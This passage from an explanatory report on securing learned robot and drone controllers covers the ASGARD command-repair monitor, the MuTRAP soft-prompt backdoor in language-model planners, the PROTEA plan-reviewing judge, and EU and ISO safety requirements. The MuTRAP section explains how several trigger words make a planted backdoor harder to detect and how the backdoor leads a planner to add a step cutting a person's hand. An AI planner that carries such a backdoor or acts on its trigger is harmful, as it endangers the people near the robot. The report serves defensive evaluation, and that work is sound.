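The monitor needs to estimate the policy's original command. During training, a "teacher" version receives the drone's state and details of the attack, such as its size and duration, and learns to restore that command. The system also learns to predict the state the drone should reach next if the original command takes effect. Because details of a real attack won't be available, a "student" version then learns to reproduce the teacher's corrections using the last 80 steps of the drone's motion and commands.

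The researchers tested ASGARD in simulation against changes to four kinds of command. The gain command scales the drone's overall speed towards its destination. The table gives the share of missions in which the drone arrived within 5 m of its target.

| Altered command | Ordinary learned controller | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 18% | 25% | 95% |
| Roll | 19% | 23% | 94% |
| Thrust | 61% | 68% | 97% |
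| Gain | 64% | 85% | 94% |
| All four | 0% | 0% | 67% |

With ASGARD, no drones crashed when the attack altered a single command, and 10% crashed when it altered all four. When ASGARD was trained only on altered pitch commands and tested on changes to the other three, it completed 77% of missions on average, compared with 49% for ARMOR. ARMOR is a weak comparison because it was designed for false sensor readings, although the researchers retrained it with information about these attacks.

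ASGARD has no separate alarm, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. It also does not measure how often ASGARD changes a correct command, which would be the equivalent mistake. Without attacks, ASGARD earned about the same reward as the ordinary controller, so any unnecessary changes seem to have been small or harmless. The monitor repairs commands before they reach the motors, so an attacker who could overwrite its output on the way would bypass the monitor. The researchers claim only that it shortens the time available for tampering.

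ASGARD would do little against most of the adversarial inputs in this field. Its monitor was trained to restore the policy's intended command, so if a patch or a false position makes the policy itself choose a harmful descent, the monitor should let that descent through. ASGARD's threat model also excludes attacks on sensors. The altitude rule, by contrast, would limit a fast descent whether the command came from a fooled policy or from tampered memory, provided the rule is applied after every component that an attacker might alter.

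### Reviewing the planned task

In many robots, a language model turns a request into a list of steps before another component carries them out. A reviewer can check this list for steps that make no sense for the task, even if they obey every limit on movement.

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) shows why a planner might need such a check. Companies often adapt a large shared model to a robot by training a soft prompt, a short set of numbers that the system adds to each request. An attacker who trains the soft prompt or supplies its training data can plant a backdoor without modifying the shared model. The backdoor has several trigger words, any of which makes the planner output a harmful plan.

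Using several trigger words makes the backdoor harder to find, because many detection methods search for one word with an unusually strong effect. The researchers tested up to 20 trigger words. In a simulated household, the planner added a step that cut someone's hand in every trial with one of these words. Popular Science describes the physical demonstration, in which a mobile robot fetched an apple as asked and then brought a plastic knife down on a model hand. MuTRAP requires the attacker to corrupt the soft prompt and get a trigger word into the request, so its results are not evidence about patches placed near a policy that has not been tampered with.

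Much the same team developed a defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), which uses a second language model as a judge. The system first trims its description of the room to the objects the plan involves. The judge then reviews each step of the plan in turn, along with the steps before it. If the step seems safe, another call to a language model updates the description and the judge moves to the next step. If not, the robot stops.

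The running description is there to catch harm that builds up over several steps. Throwing away a box is normally harmless, but not if the robot put someone's medicine in it earlier. A judge that considered each step without memory of earlier ones would miss this.

The PROTEA and MuTRAP papers appeared at the same robotics conference in 2026. Altaweel and colleagues tested PROTEA on their own dataset, HarmPlan, and not on MuTRAP's plans, although news coverage presents it as the answer to MuTRAP. They built HarmPlan by inserting 91 hand-written harmful behaviours into ordinary household plans. Its categories include fire, poisoning and lost belongings, but not cutting a person. A plan with an explicit step to cut a hand would probably be easy to catch, though these results don't show it.

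The table compares PROTEA with a single review of the whole plan. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged.

| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
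| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these models, reviewing each step instead of the whole plan caught almost no additional harmful plans and produced many more false alarms. The judges flagged steps such as walking towards a bin or throwing away clean towels. If half the test plans were harmful, Grok-3-mini's figures imply it wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless plans when it saw the whole plan and 43% when it reviewed each step. Harmful plans should be rare in a real home, so nearly all the alarms there would be false.

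PROTEA helped three other models. When they reviewed whole plans, Llama 3.3 70B caught 78.7% of the harmful ones, Mixtral 8x22B 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. They missed more when harmless steps separated the harmful ones. Removing irrelevant objects raised recall by up to about 30% on the harder plans, and the full method did best. Zhang, one of the researchers, told Popular Science that PROTEA was "reasonably accurate". That is fair only if the user picks the right version for the model. All six judges are old or small by late-2026 standards, so newer models might give a different result.

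A plan reviewer checks the written plan but does not observe the robot's movements. If the plan is to hand over an apple and a patch makes the policy grasp a knife, every written step is still correct. The reviewer also depends on an accurate description of the room, which a false label could corrupt. Plan review therefore complements a filter on movement, and neither can replace the other.

### Legal and technical requirements

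Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. The article does not set a test or an acceptable failure rate. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reports that an amending law moved the start dates of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

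The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software, data and connections from accidental or deliberate corruption. An adversarial patch on a table corrupts none of these, so a broader duty seems more relevant. Where the risks call for it, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", the control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. An independent workspace limit would be a natural way to enforce the movement space, but it is unclear whether "self-evolving behaviour" covers a policy whose weights no longer change after training.

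ISO 10218:2025 is an international standard for industrial robots and the installations that use them. It was not written for drones or household robots. Manufacturers follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. The 2025 edition adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety, alongside the existing requirements for safety functions such as emergency stops and speed limits. A manufacturer that relied on a learned policy for one of these functions would have to show that the policy was reliable enough, which the attack results make difficult. The manufacturer would not have to show this if a separate, simpler component provided the function.
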